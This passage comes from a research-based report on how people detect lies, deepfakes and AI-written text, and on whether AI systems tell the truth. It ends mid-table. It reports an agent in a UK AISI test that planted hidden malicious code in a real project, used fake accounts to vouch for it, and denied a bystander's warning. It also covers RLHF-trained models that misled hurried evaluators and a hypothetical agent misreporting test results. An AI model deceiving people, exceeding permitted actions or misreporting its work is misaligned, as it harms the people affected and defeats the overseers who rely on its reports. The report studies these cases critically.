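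Researchers disagree about how much the cognitive approach helps. Vrij and his colleagues point to more than 20 studies in its favour. Levine has criticised the evidence for a large benefit, and Erik Mac Giolla and Timothy Luke have questioned how much the approach improves human observers' judgments. One difficulty is that a technique can make liars' and truth-tellers' answers differ on average without making the difference obvious to someone who hears one answer. Trained raters with a transcript can count details, while an interviewer has to listen, think of the next question and reach a verdict. The workshop measured interviewers' verdicts but had no control group, so it cannot settle the dispute.

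### Judging by detail alone

A simpler approach is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is, ignoring nervousness, gaze and how likeable the person seems. Judges call detailed statements true and vague ones lies. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues tested this rule in research published in 2023. It should help people who are distracted by weak cues, and it takes almost no time to teach.

Studies of simple rules of this kind have reported accuracy of about 70%, which is higher than we would expect from the average study of detail. The correlation of −0.20 between detail and lying corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between liars and truth-tellers. If the amounts of detail follow two bell curves of equal width, a judge who sets the best possible threshold would be right about 58% of the time. Accuracy of 70% would require a difference of about one standard deviation.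 The rule will therefore work well only when lying reduces detail by an unusually large amount, such as in stories that are entirely false.

Judges also need to know how much detail to expect. In the workshop, suspects gave an average of 172 details in the restaurant scenario and 104 in the other scenario, a secret meeting. A judge who used the same threshold for both would have called many of the restaurant stories true and many of the meeting stories false, regardless of who was lying. Liars who know that judges treat detail as a sign of truth can also borrow details from real experiences, for example by describing last week's visit to the restaurant as if it were yesterday's.

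### What these methods require

All the methods that involve questioning take time. The detectives' interviews in the workshop lasted nearly 28 minutes on average, so one officer could complete about two an hour, far too few for an airport queue. Asking a few questions about a passenger's trip would be faster but would give the officer less to compare or check.

Most of the methods also require the questioner to know some of the facts. The investigator in the laptop case needed the door log, and the quiz interviewers knew which answers each player had got right. Even the cognitive approach, which needs no evidence, worked badly when detectives did not know which part of the story might be false. An investigator at the start of a case may not know enough to ask a diagnostic question.

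Finally, the sender has to be available and willing to answer. Jurors usually have to rely on lawyers' questions, and someone watching a recorded appeal or reading a letter cannot ask any. They can still compare a statement with documents or other people's accounts, and apply the rule about detail if they know how much detail to expect. But a suspect who refuses to speak gives the interviewer no account to compare with the evidence.

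## Recognising faces, voices, video and text made by AI

Someone who comes across a photograph or recording online usually has nobody to question about it, so they can only look or listen for signs that AI made it. Deepfakes are media that AI has produced or altered to look or sound genuine. Researchers test people's ability to detect them much as they test lie detection, by giving people a mixture of deepfakes and genuine items and asking which is which.

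Pooled results for detecting AI-made media resemble those for detecting lies. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 51 experiments with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy for still pictures of faces was 56.1%, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) covered all media, combining 56 papers with 86,155 participants, and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

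| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 26 | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Images | 18 | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 15 | 52% | 37% to 66% |

These averages are much less informative than the 54% average for detecting lies. Different groups of judges score within a few points of one another on lies, but accuracy on deepfakes depends heavily on which system made them, and the systems keep improving. The interval for audio is so wide that the true average could be anywhere from very poor to good. On another measure in the same review, based on 62 results, detection was 39%, which is worse than guessing.

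In some tests, people detect fakes better than automatic detectors do. One example is *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), in which people watched five-second videos. Their average score of 93 out of 100 means that a randomly chosen fake would look more suspicious to them than a randomly chosen genuine video about 93% of the time.

### Faces and five minutes of training

Many of the fake faces in these experiments come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. One network produces pictures of faces while another is trained to tell them from photographs, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell the difference. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of fake faces and reports that untrained people often did little better than chance at recognising high-quality fakes.

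In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues used StyleGAN3, the newest generator of its type when they collected their data. Participants saw 80 real photographs and 80 fakes, one at a time, and had up to ten seconds to judge each. Typical viewers recognised only 31% of the fakes and called a higher percentage of the real faces fake, so their d′ was below zero.

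One explanation is that GANs tend to produce average-looking faces. An average face seems familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for a sign that the face is real.

Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. They then recruited new groups of both kinds of participant and trained them for about five minutes. The training pointed out errors in six fake faces, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on ten practice faces. In a second experiment, other participants saw a real face and a fake one side by side and had to pick the fake.

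| | Typical viewers, untrained | Typical viewers, trained | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fake faces recognised | 31% | 51% | 41% | 64% |
| d′ for single faces | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Correct choices between two faces | 42% | 48% | 54% | 64% |

Training clearly helped, but it only brought typical viewers up to chance. They recognised 51% of the fakes, but their average d′ and bias imply that they also judged about half of the real faces to be fake. Trained super-recognisers had a useful skill. On the same calculation, they judged about 37% of real faces to be fake both with and without training, so their better score on fakes after training did not come from a greater readiness to call any face fake.

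The researchers did not randomly assign people to the training or include a group given bogus training. Trained participants also took almost twice as long over each face, so some of the gain may have come from looking more carefully. But among untrained participants who viewed single faces, slower people were no more accurate, so looking more carefully is less likely to be the whole explanation.

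The bigger problem is that this training depends on visible errors, which developers try to remove. Super-recognisers gained about as much from it as typical viewers, so Gray and colleagues infer that their natural advantage comes from something other than noticing errors. Researchers have not identified what that is, so it can't be taught.

Average accuracy was 62.2% across the experiments that Stockner and colleagues identified as attempts to improve detection. Diel and colleagues' figure is 65.1%, but some of their participants had help from AI or saw images that exaggerated the signs of manipulation. Both figures suggest larger gains than the 3.5 points for training in lie detection, though these gains come from comparing different experiments. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review of 40 studies, describes the results of attempts to improve detection as mixed.

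Newer image generators are not GANs, so teaching people to look for odd teeth may not help them spot these generators' images. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from real ones, even when they saw them at a reasonable size and not on a phone. The paper suggests that the most famous people may be the easiest to fake, because the system has probably learned from more pictures of them.

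### Voices and video

A listener can mistake a cloned voice for the person it imitates, or simply for a human voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes tests of both mistakes by Barrington and colleagues (2025), who cloned voices with a commercial system. Listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. The first result is probably more relevant to telephone fraud, because a parent who gets a call for help is likely to wonder whether the caller is really their child and may not think of AI.

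The largest test of how well people recognise fake voices is an online game in which players listen to a clip, as often as they like, and decide whether it is real. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed 35,532 judgments that 1,768 players made about genuine recordings and fakes from 138 systems. Players recognised 71% of the fakes overall, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to use. An automatic detector was right 94.5% of the time.

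The game tells players the answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Part of this small gain may have come from players who were doing badly leaving sooner, since people could stop whenever they liked.

Feedback on video had a similar effect. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), accuracy among 110 people rose from 63.3% to 68.0% when they judged videos again after corrective feedback. They still overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Everyone had both practice and feedback, so the study cannot separate their effects. The videos also came from collections about five years old.

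In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly judged 79% of genuine videos and 72% of fakes. They were equally confident about both kinds of video. As with detecting lies, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Conversations with a machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran five-minute versions of the test with modern chatbots and published the results in 2026. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time.

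GPT-4.5 achieved this only with detailed instructions to play a character. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the character as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Without those instructions, judges chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

A longer conversation did not help participants identify the human. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants, who had 15 minutes and chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. That is lower than the 73% for GPT-4.5 in the earlier test, but the model had changed as well as the time limit. Llama 3.1, which was told to play a character in both tests, was chosen 56% of the time in each.

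The judges may have done poorly partly because most of them made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings, which a chatbot can imitate easily. Students from the university did slightly better than participants recruited online, possibly because they could ask the other student about life on campus. Questions about campus life resemble the diagnostic questions in the cheating experiments.

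Spoken conversation is still harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), none of the voice conversation systems passed as human. Some were recognisable as machines by how they handled the conversation as well as by how they sounded.

Most people who encounter a chatbot on social media only read what it has written to someone else. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students transcripts of earlier Turing tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ELIZA. The students correctly judged whether a human or an AI had given the answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners. But the questioners had been recruited through social media, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

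Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, removed this difference by drawing both groups from the same student population. In their test of GPT-4o, readers were right 60% of the time and questioners 64%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The large gap in 2024 therefore probably came mostly from differences between the two groups of participants. Asking questions may still help, because the readers in both experiments also saw the answers to somebody else's questions.

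### People who use language models to write

Frequent users of language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do far better than any of these groups. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, at similar lengths.

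Four of the first five freelancers seldom or never used language models for writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also called 52% of the human ones AI, so they were close to guessing. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and all of them did well on the same 60 articles. On average, the fifth freelancer and the four recruits recognised 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

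The experts went on to judge four more sets of 60. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

Luck cannot explain this, though it might explain the success of some "wizards" of lie detection. The weakest of the five judged 54 of the first 60 articles correctly, and someone guessing would do that well only about once in 20 billion attempts. The researchers also found the five without screening thousands of people. They guessed from one person's success what kind of background mattered, and the next four people with that background also succeeded.

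The experts explained each verdict, and about half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as frequent use of "crucial" or "testament". Others mentioned predictable sentence patterns, unusually perfect grammar, or quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Novices misread some of these signs. For example, they took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines.

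### Why this skill may be real when lie detection is not

Even a statistical equation that combines the cues to lying would be right only about 68% of the time on new statements. AI-written text contains far more information about its origin than a statement does about whether the speaker is lying.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories, then fitted statistical models to features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The statistical models separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%.

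More than 3,800 people also saw pairs of answers, one human and one AI. Some had to pick the AI answer and others the human one. The table gives their d′ and shows how GPT-5 did on the same kind of pairs.

| Task | People judging GPT-4's answers | People judging GPT-5's answers | GPT-5 as judge of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 | 2.09 |
| Pick the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 | 2.01 |

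GPT-5's answers still contained plenty of evidence that an AI had written them, but people used it badly. People noticed the length of GPT-4's answers, while GPT-5's differed more in punctuation and the absence of typing errors. Perfect use of the cues would raise accuracy far more here than in lie detection, where it would add very little, so practice and training could help much more with recognising AI text.

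A plausible reason for the difference is that a language model writes for all its users with the same learned habits, so the same choices recur, while liars have no common source for their habits. Russell and colleagues found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Frequent users also get reliable feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows where the text came from, so every draft is a correctly labelled example. People rarely get such examples of lies. Russell and colleagues gave the experts no training and did not tell them which articles they had got wrong, so the experts must already have had the skill.

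However, nobody randomly assigned the experts to spend months working with chatbots. They had jobs such as editing and copywriting, and people who choose that work may read more closely than others even without chatbot experience.

Other studies of familiarity have had mixed results. In *Human or Machine?*, the people most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not the human answers. With GPT-4, they were not better at identifying either. In the 2025 Turing test by Rathi and colleagues, experience with language models made no significant difference. Ordinary chatbot use may teach people much less than editing a model's prose, since some of Russell and colleagues' novices also used language models, though not for writing.

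### New models and edited text

Skill at detecting lies can be very narrow. In one case, students who had scored 89% on denials of cheating scored 46% on denials of robbery. Russell and colleagues tested whether their experts' skill was equally narrow by changing the model and then disguising its text. For the last set of articles, they compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, to write articles that would fool readers who had it.

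| AI articles written by | Recognised by the majority | Recognised by the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% |
| o1-pro, with the guidebook | 100% | 0% |

As a group, the experts could still recognise AI articles after every change. None had experience of a model like o1-pro, which came out during the study, but four of the five still recognised at least 90% of its ordinary articles. The guidebook removed only some of the clues. For example, o1-pro now named real people in its articles, but gave them titles such as "Dr." far more often than human writers do.

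The fifth expert did far worse on o1-pro's articles, because this person took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and o1-pro used both. Another expert, who had never used Claude, relied heavily on a list of words typical of AI. On the set that included Claude's articles, this expert missed a fifth of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. An individual can fail badly on a new model without any warning. The majority verdict stayed accurate because the experts looked for different things, so a change in the AI's writing that fooled one of them seldom fooled the rest.

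These tests have limits. The models all date from 2024, and the human articles were professionally edited American journalism. A short message also gives a reader much less evidence than an article of several hundred words. The chatbots that passed the Turing test wrote brief, informal messages in a character designed for them. Zhao and colleagues' results show the traces becoming fainter and harder for people to use from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Frequent users may learn each new model's habits as they work with it, but nobody has yet tested this by following a group of them through several generations of models.

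The skill is also unlikely to carry over to other media. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested the same people on faces and voices. Participants did better than chance on both, but the results did not show a single underlying ability. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which super-recognisers were no better than other people at recognising deepfake videos. An editor who can spot a chatbot's prose may therefore still miss a cloned voice.

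### Rejecting what is genuine

People who worry about fakes can make the opposite mistake and dismiss genuine material. Müller and Choong think this is becoming more common. In a 2021 version of their game, with 472 players and fakes from 13 systems, players correctly accepted 72.7% of genuine recordings. By 2026 that figure had fallen to 64.1%, while the share of fakes they recognised had hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in fakes as well as before but now distrust real speech.

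The figures do not quite support that conclusion. They correspond to a fall in d′ from about 1.21 to 0.92, which means players had also become worse at telling real from fake. If only their suspicion had grown, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026. The better explanation is that the fakes improved and players also became more willing to call a clip fake.

The game may have caused some of the extra suspicion. It was supposed to use equal numbers of genuine and fake clips, but overall accuracy was 68.7%, closer to the accuracy on fakes than on genuine clips, which implies that about 65% of the judgments were of fakes. Players who learned the answer after each clip could have noticed the imbalance and called more clips fake. Two of the three collections that supplied genuine recordings in 2026 also appeared after the 2021 test, and their recordings may be harder to judge.

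People already often mistake genuine recordings for fakes, whether or not distrust is growing. The game's players rejected 36% of genuine recordings, and participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* rejected 21% of genuine videos. When fakes are rare, these mistakes will outnumber correct detections. If 50 of 1,000 voice recordings were fake, listeners with the game's 2026 scores would catch about 36 of them and reject about 341 genuine ones, so fewer than one in ten rejections would be correct.

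Russell and colleagues' experts would do much better. Across all 300 articles, each expert recognised an average of 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If 50 of 1,000 articles were AI-written, one of these experts would catch about 43 and wrongly accuse about 53 human authors. A teacher who punished students on such a verdict would, in that case, be wrong more often than right. By majority vote, the experts wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample that size the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 2%.

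False rejection also helps people who have something to hide. A politician recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is a deepfake, and listeners who already doubt genuine recordings are more likely to believe this. A campaign that only warns people about fakes could make this worse. Müller and Choong recommend that campaigns also warn against too much scepticism.

Correctly identifying whether AI made something does not establish whether its content is true. A genuine photograph of one flood, for example, can appear with a caption about another. Russell and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the articles in their experiment, because the experts seldom used accuracy as a clue. The experts' near-perfect scores therefore measure how well they recognised a style of writing.

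Some checks don't require people to recognise a fake. Someone who gets a call from a relative asking for money can hang up and ring the relative's usual number. That works however good the cloned voice is, and a relative who really needs help will still answer.

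## Judging whether an AI system is telling the truth

A reader who knows that an AI system wrote something must still decide whether to believe it. People ask chatbots about medicine and law, and they rely on AI agents, models that can act on a computer as well as write, to report on work that nobody watched. A person reading such a statement is in much the same position as the judge in a lie-detection experiment, except that the statement may be false without anyone having lied.

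### Errors, polished lies and statements the record contradicts

A false statement from an AI system may be an honest error. For example, a chatbot may give the wrong year for a treaty because its training data contained the wrong year. Nothing in the system conflicts with the answer, so it is a mistake and not a lie. A reader can check the answer by looking up the year of the treaty.

The statement may also be a human lie that a model helped write. Someone who invents an injury can ask a chatbot to turn a few notes into a convincing insurance claim. The sender is still a person, so ground truth is what happened to that person and what they believed, as in the experiments on human liars. The model may have had no information showing that the claim was false.

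The hardest case to establish is a statement that conflicts with information the model had. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program passed every test, but its action log shows that one failed. To score this as deception, researchers need to know that the statement was false and that the model had contrary information. The evidence can come from its actions, the files it opened or its written reasoning. Researchers can apply this standard without deciding whether a model has beliefs or intentions. The standard can still mislead, because a model may have received information without using it, and its written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

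Someone who sees only the finished statement may have no way to tell these three cases apart.

### How far the findings on human liars carry over

The main reason to apply the human findings to AI is that the judge is still a person. Levine's truth-default theory is about human speakers, but one advantage of believing what we hear also applies to chatbots: it saves the time needed to check everything. When lies are rare, their rarity also affects a judge's accuracy in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the statements.

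The cues to human lying are much less likely to carry over to AI systems. A text system has no face or body. People expect a nervous liar to stumble, but a model's prose can be equally fluent whether it is true or false. There is even much less reason to rely on the amount of detail, one of the better cues in people, because a language model can invent a street name as easily as it can supply a real one.

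The usual 54% accuracy is a poor estimate of how well people will judge AI statements. It may be too high, because AI statements lack even the weak cues that people give, or too low for a judge who can ask questions and check the answers.

Some kinds of questioning are much easier with a model than with a person. A suspect who has seen a piece of evidence, such as a door log, cannot forget it, so an investigator has only one chance to choose when to reveal it. With a model, she can start a new conversation that has no record of the first and reveal the evidence at a different point. She can also ask the same question a hundred times, which would tire a person. If the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since a model that has learned a false date may give it every time.

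These advantages mostly belong to people who control the model. Someone who receives a message from another person's AI agent cannot restart the agent or read its logs, but can still check its claims.

### Models trained on human approval

Training can give language models something like practice on thousands of judges who grade every attempt, which human liars seldom get. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters approve of answers that only look right, this process may teach the model to produce convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

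*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

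The researchers compared answers from before and after training. They used two reward models for the reading task, one designed for it and one based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
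|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their answers. The evaluators were just as diligent. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540). After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator tried.

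The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The time limit let evaluators check only part of the text, so the experiment shows how people judge in a hurry.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to the claim that ordinary training caused the problem. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages off so early that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not identify correct answers and had little to reward except persuasive argument.

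Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, restoring the passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern, in which the predicted ratings rose while accuracy fell slightly, disappeared. The pattern was also absent when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes. The missing text made a large difference to accuracy, but it may not fully explain the original result.

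Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because human evaluators often work with incomplete information. The critics replied that the paper never mentioned this, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help. The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the part of the experiment with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task less thoroughly, although they found shortened inputs there too.

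The human results still show how badly hurried people can do at judging a model that was rewarded during training for sounding right. After the model's training, evaluators approved most of the wrong answers in the reading task. The results are much weaker evidence that normal RLHF produces such models. The language models were also small and are now well out of date. A model that has not seen the relevant part of a passage is guessing, so many of the wrong answers were probably convincing errors rather than statements the model had reason to reject.

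### Explanations for false verdicts

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied whether an explanation makes a false verdict more believable. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could change their rating. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong, but the researchers told participants only at the end that the feedback was sometimes deceptive.

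An AI system's wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with explanations, and these explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Trusting AI less, or doing better on a test of resisting one's first intuition, did not reliably protect people. The explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support the verdict, which suggests that readers paid some attention to the argument.

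Deceptive explanations may have changed people's beliefs more than honest ones partly because of what people believed beforehand. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can become only slightly more confident in it, but much less confident. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations is more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to those two groups.

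The experiment also shows how easily researchers can mislabel statements as true or false. The researchers list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and count an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. One bad item could not produce the whole result, which also included news headlines, but a study of false statements depends on the researchers' fact-checking.

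In this experiment, the researchers asked an AI system, GPT-3, to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." and then selected the explanations they wanted. GPT-3 had no plan to deceive anyone. The results therefore concern how people respond to misleading explanations, regardless of who intended them, and do not show how often a chatbot offers one unprompted.

### An AI agent that vouched for its own code

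In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated company networks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

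In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read. The agent created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

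The code exposed the deception, so the bystander did not need to decide whether the agent's messages sounded sincere, or even whether a person had written them. Someone who relied on the messages would have seen a polite denial and agreement from an apparently independent reviewer.

That false reviewer is especially worrying because people often discover lies through information from someone else. An agent that can open several accounts can use them to support its own claims. A second opinion is useful only if the judge has reason to think it comes from a different source.

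AISI had unusually good evidence that the statements were false, because its logs showed that the same agent had written the code and controlled both accounts. It is less clear whether the agent had information that it was deceiving a real person. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent, in its written reasoning, judged that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was more likely real than not. But the agent also appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. It had picked them because of coincidental matches with names in the test.

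In *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, Thubron reports that AISI said it had not previously seen an agent deceive a real person so severely without being prompted. AISI also cautioned that it was unclear when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The test differed greatly from ordinary use because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as accepting that these choices partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic as calling it "a severe form of dishonesty".

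One case is not enough to establish how often such attempts succeed. But AISI could search the records of every run, including those in which no outsider had noticed anything. Researchers who study human lies outside the laboratory rarely have comparable records.

### Human lies reworded by a model

People can also use a language model to make their lies more believable. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere took 243 true and 262 invented stories about people's lives and had a language model reword the invented ones to seem true. In some conditions, human judges could no longer tell the reworded lies from the truth (effect sizes of −0.07 and −0.04), and a trained computer classifier's accuracy fell to chance, at 51%. In other conditions, both people and classifiers still did better than chance.

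People were already poor at detecting lies, but the result matters for methods that rely on wording. Courses on verbal content and the rule of judging by detail work only if liars and truth-tellers describe events differently. After a model rewrites an account, many of the word choices and some of the details are no longer the sender's.

An experienced editor might recognise that AI wrote a claim and still not know whether the claim was true, because an honest claimant who writes badly or in a second language may also ask a chatbot for help. To find out, the reader would have to check the claim against hospital records or other evidence, or question the claimant in person.

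*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how a language model and people reworded true and invented stories. The model was better than people at making invented stories look true to a trained classifier, but much worse at making true stories look invented. The researchers conclude that the model made general changes that signal truth, whereas people made more targeted use of the signs of lying. The first result is the greater concern for someone assessing claims, because liars want their stories to look true.

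### Computers as judges of human lies

A computer might judge statements better than people do. Researchers can train a text classifier on statements already labelled as true or false, so that it learns which patterns of wording go with each label. They then test it on statements it has not seen. A meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues (2026), cited by Pfründer and colleagues, covered 3,653 trained models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% (confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%).

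An accuracy of 74.4% is far above the 54% that people average, and somewhat above the 68% that Hartwig and Bond estimated for equations based on several cues. But classifiers are often tested on statements from the same collection they were trained on. A classifier can learn how people lie about hotels, for example, without learning anything useful about lies to the police. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* reports that accuracy in earlier studies ranged from 60% to 90% and that classifiers transferred poorly to other subjects. If one statement in twenty were a lie, even a classifier with 74.4% accuracy for both lies and truths would be right in only about 13% of its accusations.

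General-purpose models, which have had no special training in lie detection, do much worse. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the experiments used more than 19,000 AI "participants", but these were personas of that one model, not independent judges. Telling the model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy.

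In one of the experiments, the model correctly labelled 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, so it would falsely accuse about four in five honest people. It separated lies from truths about as poorly as the average human judge (a d′ of about 0.21, compared with 0.20), but was much more likely to call a statement a lie. When it assessed people's statements about their friends, it tended to judge them true instead.

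In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tried to improve AI models' judgments of deception by giving the models a theory to apply. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 written statements from hotel reviews, court cases, cheating interviews and opinions about friends. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, once with only a summary of the theory and once with relevant passages from the research as well, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

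Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the passages did not affect it. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but it greatly changed how often the models classified statements as true. Models following truth-default theory classified 88% of statements as true, compared with 32% for models following the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. Levine developed truth-default theory but did not help build the system or analyse the results.

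The theories mostly moved the models' threshold for calling something a lie, much as teaching people uninformative cues did in Masip and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on the cheating interviews ranged from 30% to 73% depending on the theory, so an agency that tested one theory on one set of interviews could easily conclude that it had either a good lie detector or a useless one.

Some general models judged statements more accurately when they were first given examples labelled as lies or truths, according to work by Miah and colleagues (2025) cited by Markowitz and Levine. Accuracy reached nearly 80% on statements from real trials, but was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The trial result needs caution because a model's training data may have included information about the outcome of a public case.

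### People who overrule an accurate machine

Many people would want a human to make the final decision about whether someone lied. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* tested how well this works. Its 373 participants read statements about events such as car accidents and operations, and decided whether each was true. With each statement they saw a verdict from what they thought was a lie-detection algorithm. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other, and told participants how accurate the algorithm was.

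The verdicts and the participants' answers were both positions on a slider from "deceptive" to "truthful", so the researchers scored them by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, counting a tie as half. A judge who guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one who always rates truths above lies has an AUC of 1. The curve shows how many truths and how many lies a judge would accept at every possible threshold, so the score does not depend on which threshold the judge uses.

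| | Algorithm alone | People who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
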